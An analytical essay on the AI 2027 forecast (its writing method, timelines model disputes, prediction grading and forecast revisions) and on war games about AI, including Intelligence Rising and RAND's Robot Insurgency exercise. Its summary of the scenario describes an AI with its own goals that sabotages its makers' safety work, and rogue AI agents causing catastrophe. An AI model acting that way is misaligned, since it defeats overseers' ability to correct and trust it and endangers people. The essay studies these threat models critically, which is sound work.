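The other half of the argument is that critics can grade a concrete story. The authors invited people to publish their disagreements and offered thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios, so that people could see years later who was right. People outside the project also want checkable predictions from others. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but asks for a sharper definition and for predictions about intermediate steps.

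### How the authors wrote it

Lifland wrote the first draft early in 2024, with some help from Kokotajlo. The team wrote one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. Then they threw that version away and repeated the process. About 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people informed the result.

Lifland explains that choosing the most likely next event at every step produces a scenario with too few surprises. If there is a 3% chance each month of some wild event, the most likely outcome in any single month is that nothing wild happens, so a writer following this rule will never include such an event. Yet the chance of at least one in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. The team tried to correct for this, but Lifland thinks they probably should have included more surprises.

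They also had to pick details they thought unlikely. The AI in the story needed particular goals, and any specific choice would have been improbable. Lifland recalls giving the chosen goals a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. But they tried to write what they thought most likely for the broad course of events, such as how fast AI improves and whether governments step in. So a reader can't grade every sentence as an equally serious prediction.

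The second ending is a partial exception to the method. After finishing the first, the team wrote another branch to show a more hopeful outcome. They found it harder because they were now steering towards a result, which Kokotajlo had set out to avoid in 2021. Lifland's reasons for including it are that it is useful to see what success would require, and that a single ending would have made the team look more certain than they were.

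### What happens in the story

In the scenario, AI agents in 2025 are impressive in demonstrations but unreliable at work. A fictional American company called OpenBrain builds the largest data centres in history and concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. By early 2026, software progress is one and a half times as fast as people alone could manage.

Early in 2027, China steals OpenBrain's best model. AI then takes over coding, and after that the rest of AI research, with each system helping to build a better one. By the end of the year OpenBrain has superintelligence, AI much better than the best people at every cognitive task. The AI has also acquired goals of its own. Researchers see signs that it is sabotaging their safety work, someone leaks a memo to the *New York Times*, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to carry on.

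In the "race" ending they carry on. AI systems come to run the economy and the government, and the American and Chinese systems strike a deal that serves neither country. In 2030 the systems kill nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending the company switches to a safer way of building AI, and the American systems stay loyal to people.

### The most likely year and the median year

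The title makes it easy to misread the forecast. When the scenario came out, 2027 was the authors' mode, or most likely year, for AGI. Their medians ranged from 2028 to 2035, as Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in the scenario's footnotes. An author with a median of 2035 could call 2027 the most likely single year and still think there was about an even chance that AGI would take at least another decade.

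The first edition explained this in a footnote. In November 2025 the authors moved the explanation into the foreword "to prevent misunderstandings", but even people who followed the project closely confused the mode with the median. In an online discussion of the scenario's early record, one commenter said the authors had always called the story faster than their mode, and an author replied that it was faster than their median.

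This mistake leads to false reports. Kokotajlo's median slipped to 2029 during 2025. A journalist who thought he had originally expected 2027 would report a two-year delay, though the earliest median in the group had been 2028 from the start. The group has sometimes added to the confusion, as when it gave a later update the headline "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

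The team also chose the date because it was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. His median had moved later by the time they finished, but Lifland says that shifting the plot to 2028 or 2029 would have been a great deal of work, so they left it. A forecast written as a story is harder to revise than a probability, because moving the plot by a year means rewriting the politics, the computing power and everything else that depends on the date.

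### The argument over the timelines model

The story came with several research supplements, including a statistical model of when AI would match the best human programmers while being much faster and cheaper. A computational physicist who blogs as titotal examined the model's code and published a long, harsh critique.

One part of the model used METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, this time with 80% reliability. The length started at 15 minutes in 2025 and doubled every 4.5 months. The forecasters split most of their probability equally between two possibilities. In one, the doubling time stayed constant, apart from a separate adjustment for AI's help with research. In the other, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

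The 10% has a drastic effect. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, the third about 3.6, and the total time for any number of doublings can never exceed

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months.

So the curve reaches infinity within four years, whatever its starting point. Even if AI could manage only tasks lasting a billionth of a second in 2025, it would manage tasks lasting a trillion years by the same date. titotal complained that the authors gave thin reasons for such an unusual curve and treated the 10% as exactly known, though it was one of the most important numbers in the model.

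He also ran the model backwards. It implied that AI had made research about 66% faster than in 2022, while one of the model's forecasters estimated the gain at 3% to 30%. A graph that the authors had shared to illustrate their forecast didn't come from the model. On the graph, each doubling was 15% easier than the last, and two early data points were missing.

Lifland read the critique before it appeared and accepted parts of it. He dropped one of the arguments for the accelerating curve, put uncertainty around the 10%, and ran new simulations. He also agreed that the graph did not represent them. He still defends the curve. He told AXRP that an AI that is better than people at everything should be able to finish tasks of any length, so the trend has to bend upwards eventually. He also thinks that going from hundred-year tasks to five-hundred-year tasks takes fewer new skills than going from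 one minute to five, though he admits he has trouble stating this rigorously. In the group's newer model, he gives about 90% probability to some kind of accelerating curve, up from 45%.

titotal was right about the model, on the whole, and the authors have since replaced it. The damage to the story is smaller than it looks, because the story's dates came from Kokotajlo's judgement and the team built the model late, mainly to explain their reasoning. But many readers took the scenario seriously because it seemed to rest on careful modelling, and that impression was wrong. Lifland himself had not trusted the model fully. It gave the end of 2028 for a superhuman coder, and he moved his own median to 2030 to allow for mistakes he hadn't found.

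### Grading the first nine months

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compared the scenario with events. It estimated a pace multiplier for each numerical prediction, where 1 means that the world is moving as fast as the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. OpenAI's valuation is a rough example. It was $300 billion when the scenario came out and $500 billion in October 2025. The scenario had the leading company worth $500 billion in June, so a rise that took two or three months in the scenario took six in reality, which is less than half the pace.

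The authors estimated that overall progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, but this figure is rough because it depends on how they averaged. A plain average of all fifteen predictions gives 75%, and the median is 84%. Seven of the predictions were about computing power, which had mostly kept pace with the scenario, so the authors first grouped the predictions into categories to count computing power only once. This gave 58% to 66%. Their reason for grouping is sound, since the main dispute is about how capable AI becomes with a given amount of computing power, and the choice lowered their own grade.

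The clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI fixes real software bugs. The authors predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. It reached 74.5%, so the gain was about a fifth of what they expected. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the forecast, reaching an annual rate of about $20 billion compared with $18 billion in the scenario.

METR's task lengths were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the original model in which AI takes over coding by March 2027, which would count as a hit. Compared with the misdrawn graph that was published, they were growing at only 0.66 times the forecast pace. Readers who judged the forecast by that graph, as they had been invited to do, would have called it a clear miss.

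The prediction that matters most to the plot, "uplift" (the amount by which AI speeds up AI research), did worst, at only about 17% of what the story called for. Most of the shortfall arose because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the story began.

The authors said that most of their descriptive predictions were on pace. As predicted, AI agents for personal errands struggled to find users, and coding agents started to change programming. But some of the predictions were easy to make. For example, the scenario has companies training their models to follow a written specification, which the authors concede was already happening in April 2025. They expected OpenBrain to lead its rivals by three to nine months, but the actual gap between the top American companies was two months at most.

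*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside check from the autumn of 2025, was more favorable. It concluded that essentially all of *AI 2027*'s predictions for August had come true by the end of September, which put the world about a month behind. Taking six months to cover a five-month forecast is about 83% of the predicted pace. But "essentially all" is too generous, because the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 81% even at the end of the year, short of the predicted 85%. The check also acknowledged that these were the easiest predictions to verify.

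FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) comes from forecasters who contributed to the original timelines work and had expected slower progress. They found the parallels between the scenario and real events unnerving. In the scenario, AI becomes good at hacking as a side effect of learning to code. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious security flaws, and that this ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning. Anthropic gave only about 40 organisations access to the model, much as the fictional company OpenBrain keeps a model to itself in January 2027.

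Some of the other parallels are looser. FutureSearch matches the sidelining of safety-minded employees in the story with the Pentagon's attempt to blacklist a whole company, Anthropic, for refusing to drop its limits on military use. Anyone looking for parallels in a long story will find some, and FutureSearch acknowledges that it has no way to measure how many details were right. Although the people at FutureSearch felt unnerved, they moved their median for superhuman coders by only one year, from 2032 to 2031.

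### How the forecasts moved

The authors' forecast dates moved later through 2025, then earlier again in 2026. The most useful milestone to follow is the "automated coder", an AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
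| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives the reasons for the April change. New measurements from METR led Kokotajlo to cut his estimate of the doubling time for task length from 5.5 months to 4. He also reduced the length of the tasks he thought an automated coder would need to handle from three years to one, because a new Anthropic model had impressed him. Anyone can look up the METR measurements, but the second revision was a change of mind about what the measurements mean, which no data could have forced.

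The scenario itself was another input. The authors write a detailed path, wait, check whether events are roughly following it, and rescale the remaining dates. The start of 2027 is about 21 months after the scenario's publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, 21 months of events take about 32 months, which moves the takeover of coding to late 2027. The authors added some more time because they expected growth in computing power to slow.

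By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, up from 65%. Part of the increase may come from the team's removal of old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, where SWE-bench had been the worst miss. Removing expired predictions makes sense for estimating the current speed, but it means the two figures are not directly comparable.

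The August review also covered the story's first big political event. In mid-2026, China's government was supposed to "wake up", merge its AI companies' research and concentrate their computing power in one place. The review found no sign of this and called the section a miss.

They were more uncertain about dates than the medians suggest. Lifland's August forecast gave the automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after October 2070. Kokotajlo's range was much narrower, from January 2027 to April 2030. The two wrote the same scenario and looked at the same data, but they disagreed by decades about how late the automated coder might arrive.

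### The November 2026 update

The largest revision came after METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research from the inside. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. The underlying scores, on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

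The number is less firm than the interval makes it look. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the number to 1.4. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

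Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. (Attributing 80% of a doubling to AI gives about this figure, since 2 to the power 0.8 is 1.74.) In *AI 2027*, the acceleration due to AI reaches that level five months later, around April 2027. The world was therefore ahead of the scenario on this measure, although in February it had been further behind on it than on any other.

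Everyone who wrote the update now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. This is AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than work without it. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In August, Lifland's median forecast for automated coding, an easier milestone, was 2030.

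Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's own model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of such an acceleration by November at under 4%. The original story, written largely from judgement in 2024 and early 2025, came closer on this measure than the model the group had spent over a year improving.

When something that unlikely seems to happen, either the model or the measurement is wrong. A search for faults in the model found several candidates but didn't settle on one. The measurement deserved as much suspicion. If METR's lower figure of 1.4 is nearer the truth and AI's share is still 80%, AI is speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.3, and most of the surprise goes away.

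Other readers of the METR report moved their forecasts less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the update but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little under 50%. He noted that small changes in how fast progress accelerates can move the forecast dates a lot, and asked why people had needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying.

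### Tadepalli's objection

Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings when they appeared but later changed his mind. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the report is evidence about whether AI is speeding up AI research, but that forecasters have also treated it as evidence that an excellent AI researcher would soon lead to AI that is excellent at everything. People who expect superintelligence to take a long time mostly doubt this second claim. Skill in other fields may need data that someone has to collect in the real world, and METR's observations at Anthropic don't address that possibility.

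He also questions how much of the acceleration AI caused. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models, but Tadepalli noticed that it did not rule out faster growth in the computing power used for experiments. A company whose researchers have become more productive would want to give them more computing power for experiments. In one published model, doubling the growth of that computing power would by itself speed up progress by a factor of 1.24.

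In informal polls, Anthropic's researchers reported that AI made them up to 12 times faster. Tadepalli calculated that with even a sevenfold gain, the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its AI, and he doubts that anyone there believes this. OpenAI's researchers gave answers to a similar question that imply a gain of about 1.3 times. That survey compared new models with an older one, GPT-5.2, so it leaves out whatever help the older model already gave, but this can't explain much of the gap between 1.3 and 7.

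These two points weaken the claim that AI is already driving its own improvement. They weaken the 2027 forecast less, because one of the methods behind it doesn't depend on what caused the recent pace. That method extrapolates the pace without further acceleration and still reaches a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. A critic would have to argue that the pace was overestimated or that it won't last, and growth in experimental computing power might well not last. Tadepalli's point about the later link is stronger. It applies to the scenario as much as to the update, since the second half of *AI 2027* depends on AI researchers quickly leading to AI that outperforms people at everything.

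### What early grades show about later steps

The predictions that people have graded so far mostly extend trends in benchmark scores, revenue and data-centre spending that were visible in April 2025. Getting them roughly right shows an understanding of those trends, which deserves credit because many experts had underestimated them. But it is little evidence of whether an AI will hide its goals from its makers, or how a committee would vote after finding out, since someone who expected AI to stall just short of human level could have made the same predictions for 2025.

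Even on speed, early data can't distinguish between very different futures. The original timelines model has two curves, before any adjustment for AI's help with research. On the first, the doubling time stays at 4.5 months, so three doublings take 13.5 months. On the second, it starts at 4.5 months and each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, so three doublings take 12.2 months. Measurements of AI are much too noisy to detect a gap of five or six weeks, so a forecaster could be on pace for the first year with either curve. But ten doublings take 45 months on the first curve and 29 on the second, and twenty take seven and a half years on the first and a little over three on the second.

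For the same reason, the February grading concluded that even at the end of 2026 it would probably be hard to be highly confident about whether the takeoff would begin in 2027.

The pace multiplier turns every delay into a lower speed. If superhuman coders don't appear in March 2027, the authors can say that the world is moving at 80% of the scenario's pace, and later at 60%, without ever having to say that the story was wrong. Their method does check whether events are "veering off in a different direction entirely", but they haven't said what would count. The absence of the predicted Chinese merger might have counted, since the later arms race grows out of that merger, but they recorded it as a miss within a story that was still roughly on track. They could fix this by writing a short list, in advance, of events that would make them abandon the story. A rival scenario in equal detail that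 agreed with *AI 2027* about 2025 and disagreed about 2027 would also fix it, because a grader could then judge which of the two had done better.

Since August 2026 the authors have also said explicitly that their dates assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The November update calls for companies to pause, or at least slow down substantially. If they do, and no superhuman AI researcher appears in 2027, nobody will be able to tell whether the forecast was right.

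## The view that games reveal decisions analysis would miss

At the turning point of *AI 2027*, a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to carry on with an AI that seems to be sabotaging their safety work. The authors wrote both outcomes themselves. A game designer would instead have ten people play the committee, give them the evidence, and see how they vote. Advocates of serious games think this produces ideas and decisions that no author would have thought of alone.

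The best-known argument for this view comes from a 1987 essay by Thomas Schelling, a Nobel-winning economist who took part in nuclear crisis games with American officials in the early 1960s. The blog Conversable Economist (2020) reprints long extracts from the essay. Schelling first notes that games hold people's attention and let an official try out a policy he would not yet want to propose seriously, or mock his own government while playing a Soviet leader. But he admits that these ordinary advantages don't explain why careful analysis couldn't, in principle, reach the same insights.

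Schelling calls his explanation an impossibility theorem. However rigorous or imaginative a person is, he cannot "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him". An analyst who works through a crisis alone can give the opponent only the moves he thinks of himself, and a real opponent will make others. Playing against other people also shows the analyst how his own moves look from the other side. Schelling writes that the American naval blockade in the Cuban missile crisis was mainly a message to the Soviet leader, and that even the choice between calling it a blockade and calling it a quarantine mattered. An analyst can decide what he wants to communicate, but he needs someone else to tell him how it comes across.

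The theorem correctly shows that a second person helps, but not that the two need to play a game. A colleague who reads a draft plan and writes "what if they do this instead?" has also supplied something the author lacked. The game's advantage is that the opponent wants to win and has to answer a particular move before the next one comes, which is a better prompt for ideas than a request for comments.

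The theorem also applies to groups. If something would never occur to anyone in the room, it won't come up no matter how often they play. A move can also surprise everyone even if no real government would make it.

### What came out of Schelling's own games

Schelling described his games from the early 1960s in an interview with the broadcaster WGBH. They usually began with an uprising in East Germany. Soviet troops moved in, and the small American, British and French garrisons in Berlin needed rescue or reinforcement. Schelling expected it to be easy to push the players to the brink of nuclear war. The organisers of the first game thought the fighting would turn nuclear so quickly that they planned to study what happened at the headquarters of America's nuclear bombers. After many games, almost nothing had happened there. The organisers also tried to provoke each team with false information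 about the other, but this rarely worked.

A game like this can produce three different things: questions, experience, and claims about what would happen in reality. A game that French, British, German and American players held together is a good example of how questions emerge. Their governments had agreed in advance what to do in each of three stages of a crisis, and wanted to know how much the agreement would help. After two and a half days, everybody agreed that the main change was that they now argued about which stage they were in instead of what to do next, using the same arguments as before. Someone who doubts that the game was realistic can still accept this finding, because they can read the agreement and see whether it defines the stages clearly.

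The officials also practised making decisions of this kind with allies and under pressure, which might help them in a real crisis even if nobody wrote down any findings. To test this, researchers would have to compare players with similar people who hadn't played.

The third product, a claim about what would happen, is the hardest to justify. Schelling hoped the games meant that real escalation is hard to start. He was more confident that the Americans then in high office could not bring themselves to be reckless, even in a game. The games showed much less about the Soviet Union, since Americans played the Soviet side too, and Schelling thought they assumed the Soviets were as cautious as they were. He also concluded that speed often mattered more than numbers, since a platoon ready within 24 hours could do what would later need a whole company. That may be right, but whether it holds in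 a game depends on the judgment of the people running it.

### When a game is worth playing

The military analysts Perla and McGrady argue in *Why Wargaming Works* (2011) that a wargame's main product is the players' experience. They attribute a game's success to something "less tangible than facts or models", which leaves the participants better able to face real decisions. According to the summary in World Politics Review's *Over the Horizon*, Perla and McGrady think a good wargame works as a story in which the players care about winning and losing, and this makes their decisions more realistic.

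Playing a game doesn't necessarily make people's decisions more realistic, even if they learn more from a defeat they have suffered than from one they have read about. A player who badly wants to win may take risks that a president wouldn't, because the consequences end with the game. Schelling thought his officials were as careful in the game as they would be in real life, but officials have habits and reputations to protect. Graduate students playing the same roles might be less careful.

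Edward Parson, a scholar of environmental policy, argued in a 1996 book chapter that a game is worthwhile when the stakes are high enough to justify the effort and the problem is too complex for the standard methods of analysing decisions. He added three conditions: the outcome depends on how several parties' decisions interact, nobody knows exactly what choices the parties have, and large organisations may have to work together. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020) use these criteria in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* to justify a game about AI. Drawing on the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong, they add that large changes should be likely and that the decision makers should be in conflict.

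AI seems to meet all of these conditions. An American AI company's actions depend on its rivals and on two or three governments. No handbook lists a president's options when a company announces that its AI has started to improve itself. The company, the armed forces and the electricity grid's operators might have to work together within days.

But Parson's conditions describe problems on which other methods do badly, and games may do badly on them too. If nobody knows what choices a president would have, the referee doesn't know what those choices would lead to, which makes the game's adjudication less reliable. *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007), by A Horse of Peas, explains why crisis games had an easier subject in the Cold War. Two adversaries mattered far more than anybody else, so the organisers could play all the other countries themselves, and in a crisis the top leaders would take over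 from the usual bureaucracy. Even so, Schelling, Robert Levine and William Jones argued over the method's strengths and weaknesses in a series of internal RAND drafts in 1964. Levine republished the whole exchange in 1991 because he thought the issues were still relevant.

### How *Intelligence Rising* works

*Intelligence Rising* is the longest-running game about advanced AI whose designers have published their methods. Avin and colleagues describe running more than 30 free-form events in its first two years, with between 3 and 70 participants, who chose their own roles. One game ended in 2035 with 17% unemployment, a public that was mostly content because of a universal basic income, and a Chinese plan to found a small city on Mars. Someone had also built AGI, and sources' estimates of the chance that it was safe ranged from 25% to 75%. The players enjoyed themselves, but the games varied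 so much that they were hard to compare, and the designers found few patterns in them.

They then built a more structured version for eight players in four teams, which represent the governments of the United States and China and the technology companies Alphabet and Tencent. Each government has a president and a defence chief, and each company has a chief executive and a head of its AI laboratory. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI*, more recent games have used companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek and take four to five hours.

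The main board is a technology tree, a chart of AI technologies in which teams must develop simpler ones before more advanced ones. Each technology makes new products and capabilities available. To develop anything, openly or in secret, a team commits some of its limited AI "talent" and rolls one die for each unit. The facilitator also tracks "world chaos", a measure of general instability that rises when AI causes harm or distracts governments from other problems.

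In each turn, the teams negotiate and then choose their actions. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe a version in which every team does research and also gets two policy actions a turn, such as a new law, a treaty or an act of espionage. The facilitator rules on whether the policy actions succeed, then tells everyone how the world has changed before the next turn begins.

The designers also faced the problem Eli Lifland noticed in *AI 2027*, that a story made only of likely steps contains too few surprises. In the early games, they told players that about one action in ten should be something the player thought had a 10% chance of happening in reality. This sensible rule would have been easy to give to authors too.

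### A turn in the middle of a game

The following turn is invented but follows the game's procedure. The facilitator announces that unemployment is rising and that two companies are one step away from building an AI that can do most scientific research. The American president proposes that both countries forbid their companies to build it, and the Chinese president agrees in front of everyone.

The teams then write down their actions. The American company publicly puts two units of talent into a product that will earn money and secretly puts four into the forbidden step. China's government uses one policy action to offer to share its safety research and the other to spy on the American company.

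Suppose the forbidden step requires at least one six. With four dice, the company's chance of success is 1 − (5/6)⁴, or about 52%, compared with about 31% if it had rolled two. The facilitator decides whether the spies find anything, perhaps with another roll. In the next update, everybody hears about the product and the offer to share research, but only the Chinese players hear that the company has broken the agreement. They have a few minutes to decide whether to expose the company, copy its work or attack it.

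Schelling's argument applies well to this turn. An analyst would probably have predicted that somebody would cheat, but would have been less likely to predict the exact position of the Chinese players. They know about the cheating only because they were spying on a partner in a new agreement, so they can't reveal it without also revealing the spying.

But the players determined only part of what happened. The designers decided that the forbidden step exists and that four units of talent have an even chance of reaching it, and the facilitator decided whether the spying worked. Decisions depend on odds like these. A company that cheats for a 52% chance of winning might not cheat for a 5% chance, and no one knows which number is closer to reality.

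### What the facilitators learned from 43 games

The facilitators ran 43 games between 2020 and 2024. Gruetzemacher and colleagues then tried to collect what the facilitators had learned, and listed twelve recurring patterns. An author who hadn't facilitated any games led this part of the work.

One of these is a race between the companies, which tend to emphasise safety when they talk to governments while "often deprioritizing it internally". Governments that fall behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying very powerful AI, and Axios reports that the developers have become more concerned about this over time. Players often reach international agreements, but these prove fragile. The finding most relevant to safety is that no team delayed deploying an AI because of imminent safety concerns.

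The 43 games were not independent trials, because the same few people ran them under similar rules. If they had been independent, zero delays would make a true rate above about 7% per game unlikely. The team also has forms for only 17 of the games, so it must have relied largely on memory for the rest, and zero delays in 17 games is compatible with a rate of up to about 16%.

The bigger problem is that the rules encourage a race. Avin and colleagues write that they made talent scarce to explore competition, and that scarcity creates tension between the players. The technology tree rewards teams for moving forward. The designers also assumed fast progress in AI, partly because a game set in the politics of 2100 would be hard to play and partly because it is more dramatic. They acknowledge this bias and tell players about it in every debrief. Still, when players race in such a game, it is hard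 to tell how much of the racing comes from the players. The designers could find out by running some games under rules that let a team win by holding back.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues admit that the facilitators designed the game, ran it and judged it. A facilitator who expects races may rule that secret research succeeds, which gives the other teams a reason to race. Years later, the same facilitator may remember the race as something the players did. Having an outsider lead the interviews helped a little, because the facilitators had to explain their impressions to someone who didn't share them, but the outsider couldn't recover what nobody had written down.

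Some of the earlier observations are more convincing because the designers had no obvious reason to expect them. As the number of available technologies grew, players felt overwhelmed. They picked research projects at random, settled for the first one that looked good enough, or fixed on a distant goal and ignored everything else. Avin and colleagues think the game's design partly caused this, but that it may also be a real problem if AI speeds up AI research. A good question for a company is who will choose among the projects when AI systems propose hundreds a week.

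The designers' claims for the game have varied. The 2020 paper gives two purposes, training people and exploring possible futures. It also says role-playing has a good forecasting record, citing experiments in which people who acted out a conflict predicted its outcome better than people who only thought about it. Gruetzemacher later applied the game's results to current events, telling Axios that a new government in Washington can strongly affect how the race in the game goes, and that this is "exactly what we're seeing right now". An unrecorded impression from a game with the problems above is weak support for that claim about the world.

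Gruetzemacher would also like members of the Trump administration to play, so that they realise some coordination on AI development is necessary. He may well be right, but an organiser who hopes players will reach a certain conclusion shouldn't also decide what happens in the game when they ignore it.

### RAND's *Robot Insurgency*

RAND's exercises have less of this problem because there is hardly anything to judge. The players all sit on one committee, and RAND writes the second turn in advance. Schelling's argument also gives these exercises less support, because no opponent is trying to outwit the players and any surprises have to come from their colleagues on the committee.

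The method is older than the current interest in AI. RAND used "The Day After" exercises to study nuclear proliferation and later, in *Strategic Information Warfare*, attacks on computer networks. According to *A Horse of Peas*, the original idea was to repeat one game many times with people from Washington's policy community to identify the main schools of thought.

For the AI series, Smith and colleagues kept the exercise to two hours so that they could repeat it with many different groups. It requires no preparation. The crisis takes place 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present. In one scenario, *Robot Insurgency*, a cyberattack that killed 26 people in Los Angeles turns out to be the work of rogue AI agents. The team ran this scenario four times over two months, starting in the spring of 2025, and RAND published the results that October.

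The groups were very different. "Principals" in the table are senior officials of the kind who sit on the real committee.

| Run | Current or former principals | Current or former government staff | Senior analysts | Junior analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Two-thirds of the 50 players were analysts, from RAND or elsewhere. The third run had no principals, and nine of its twelve players were junior analysts. Smith and colleagues add that only two of the groups had principals in roles they knew from experience. The exercise is therefore poor evidence of what an American government would do. It can still produce good questions, because a junior analyst is as able as a cabinet secretary to notice that a plan is missing.

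The main finding was that the players wanted very different responses depending on who was behind the attack. If it was China, they saw an act of war and wanted to act before China moved elsewhere, for example against Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help within days to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its help at the same time, so players in all four runs wanted the government to invest in identifying attackers quickly.

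An analyst could have worked out much of this on paper by listing the possible culprits and the best response to each. The designers also made attribution important by hiding the attacker in the first turn. The exercise does add some evidence that people with government experience get stuck at this point when they are under time pressure.

Players also looked for responses that would be worthwhile whoever was to blame. RAND calls these "no-regret" options, and they are close to what scenario planners call robust options. The players suggested strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have taken over, and planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. Isolating data centres is less clearly a no-regret option than the other two, because the players said in the same sessions that they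 didn't know how their emergency measures would affect the economy and society.

Some of the most useful points did not come up in every run. In one, players realised that an AI that had spread through the world's networks would probably have compromised the telephone system too, so the government might have no safe way to contact companies and allies. At least two other groups didn't mention this, although every group recommended measures that depended on such contact. Two groups discussed what to ask of the public, but neither reached agreement. Some players wanted civilians to destroy robots that might be dangerous, while others objected that this could wreck machines the country needed for its recovery.

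This suggests treating such a game as a search, in which the number of runs matters a great deal. If an idea has a one-in-four chance of coming up in any run, four runs will miss it about 32% of the time (0.75⁴), and ten runs about 6% of the time. RAND held ten runs of *Viral Uplift*, a later scenario in which an AI-designed virus escapes and causes a pandemic. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) report that its 119 players ranked disease surveillance and early warning as the most important capability to build, which would also be useful in a natural pandemic.

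RAND mostly claims the first of the three products. Smith and colleagues say that their list of missing capabilities isn't exhaustive, and they don't claim that a real committee would behave like the players. RAND emphasizes the experience more on its website, where its Center for the Geopolitics of AGI describes its "hundreds" of simulations as preparation for policymakers, industry leaders and foreign partners.

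The Robot Insurgency report contains one forecast, which comes before the exercise. Smith and colleagues think American policy on AGI is more likely to develop through crises than through laws passed in advance, which is why they study crises. The players' behaviour can't confirm this forecast, because the crisis has already begun when the game starts.

The exercise also cannot show that the capabilities on the players' list would help. Smith and colleagues plan to run the scenario again and give some groups better-protected infrastructure or the ability to identify the attacker quickly. That would be closer to an experiment, but with a fixed second turn, the groups could only tell RAND that they felt better equipped.

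### How *Two Moonshots* differs

In another RAND scenario, *Two Moonshots*, the disagreement is about the technology. American intelligence agencies report that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within twelve months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has reached AGI and asks for government support. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe six runs of the scenario.

The players had to decide whether to believe either claim, and then what being first would mean. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured aggressive measures, some of which would have bypassed normal government procedures. Players who worried more about threats to humanity were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China. How much time they had to respond also depended on what each player meant by AGI.

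In *Robot Insurgency*, the organisers could settle the main dispute by announcing who the attacker was. Organisers of a game about AGI can't do this, because nobody knows whether the first country to build AGI will keep its lead. Players with different beliefs about that will recommend different policies, and their recommendations show which belief each policy depends on. This is useful to a government, and close to the method's original purpose. But the result of a vote among the players would mostly reflect who attended.

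### War games inside AI companies

AI companies also run exercises. Curi (2026) gave the original public account in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, an Axios story from 9 October. Curi reports that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are privately working through what would happen after a catastrophe caused by AI. The executives think the most likely kind is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water.

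This is close to the crisis in *Robot Insurgency*, but RAND's players wanted to know who was responsible and how to stop it, while the executives want to know what angry voters and politicians would do to their companies. Their planners assume that the Democrats would move fast to shut down AI and then struggle, because so much of the economy depends on building data centres and anyone can already download many capable models.

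An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed part of the story, saying that the company holds preparedness exercises in which teams discuss a range of scenarios, and that these scenarios "are not treated as inevitable". Anthropic declined to comment. OpenAI's description fits a tabletop exercise, but Curi doesn't mention roles, turns or a referee, so "war game" may overstate what the companies do. They have published no results.

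As far as outsiders can tell, the companies want preparation and some influence from these exercises. According to Curi, the planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. Executives don't expect regulation to pass now, but they want to shape the laws that politicians will turn to after a disaster. There is nothing wrong with preparing for that, but it means the exercises start from the companies' interests. Schelling's theorem is a good reason to invite regulators and victims, since a group of executives may never think of the objections they would raise.

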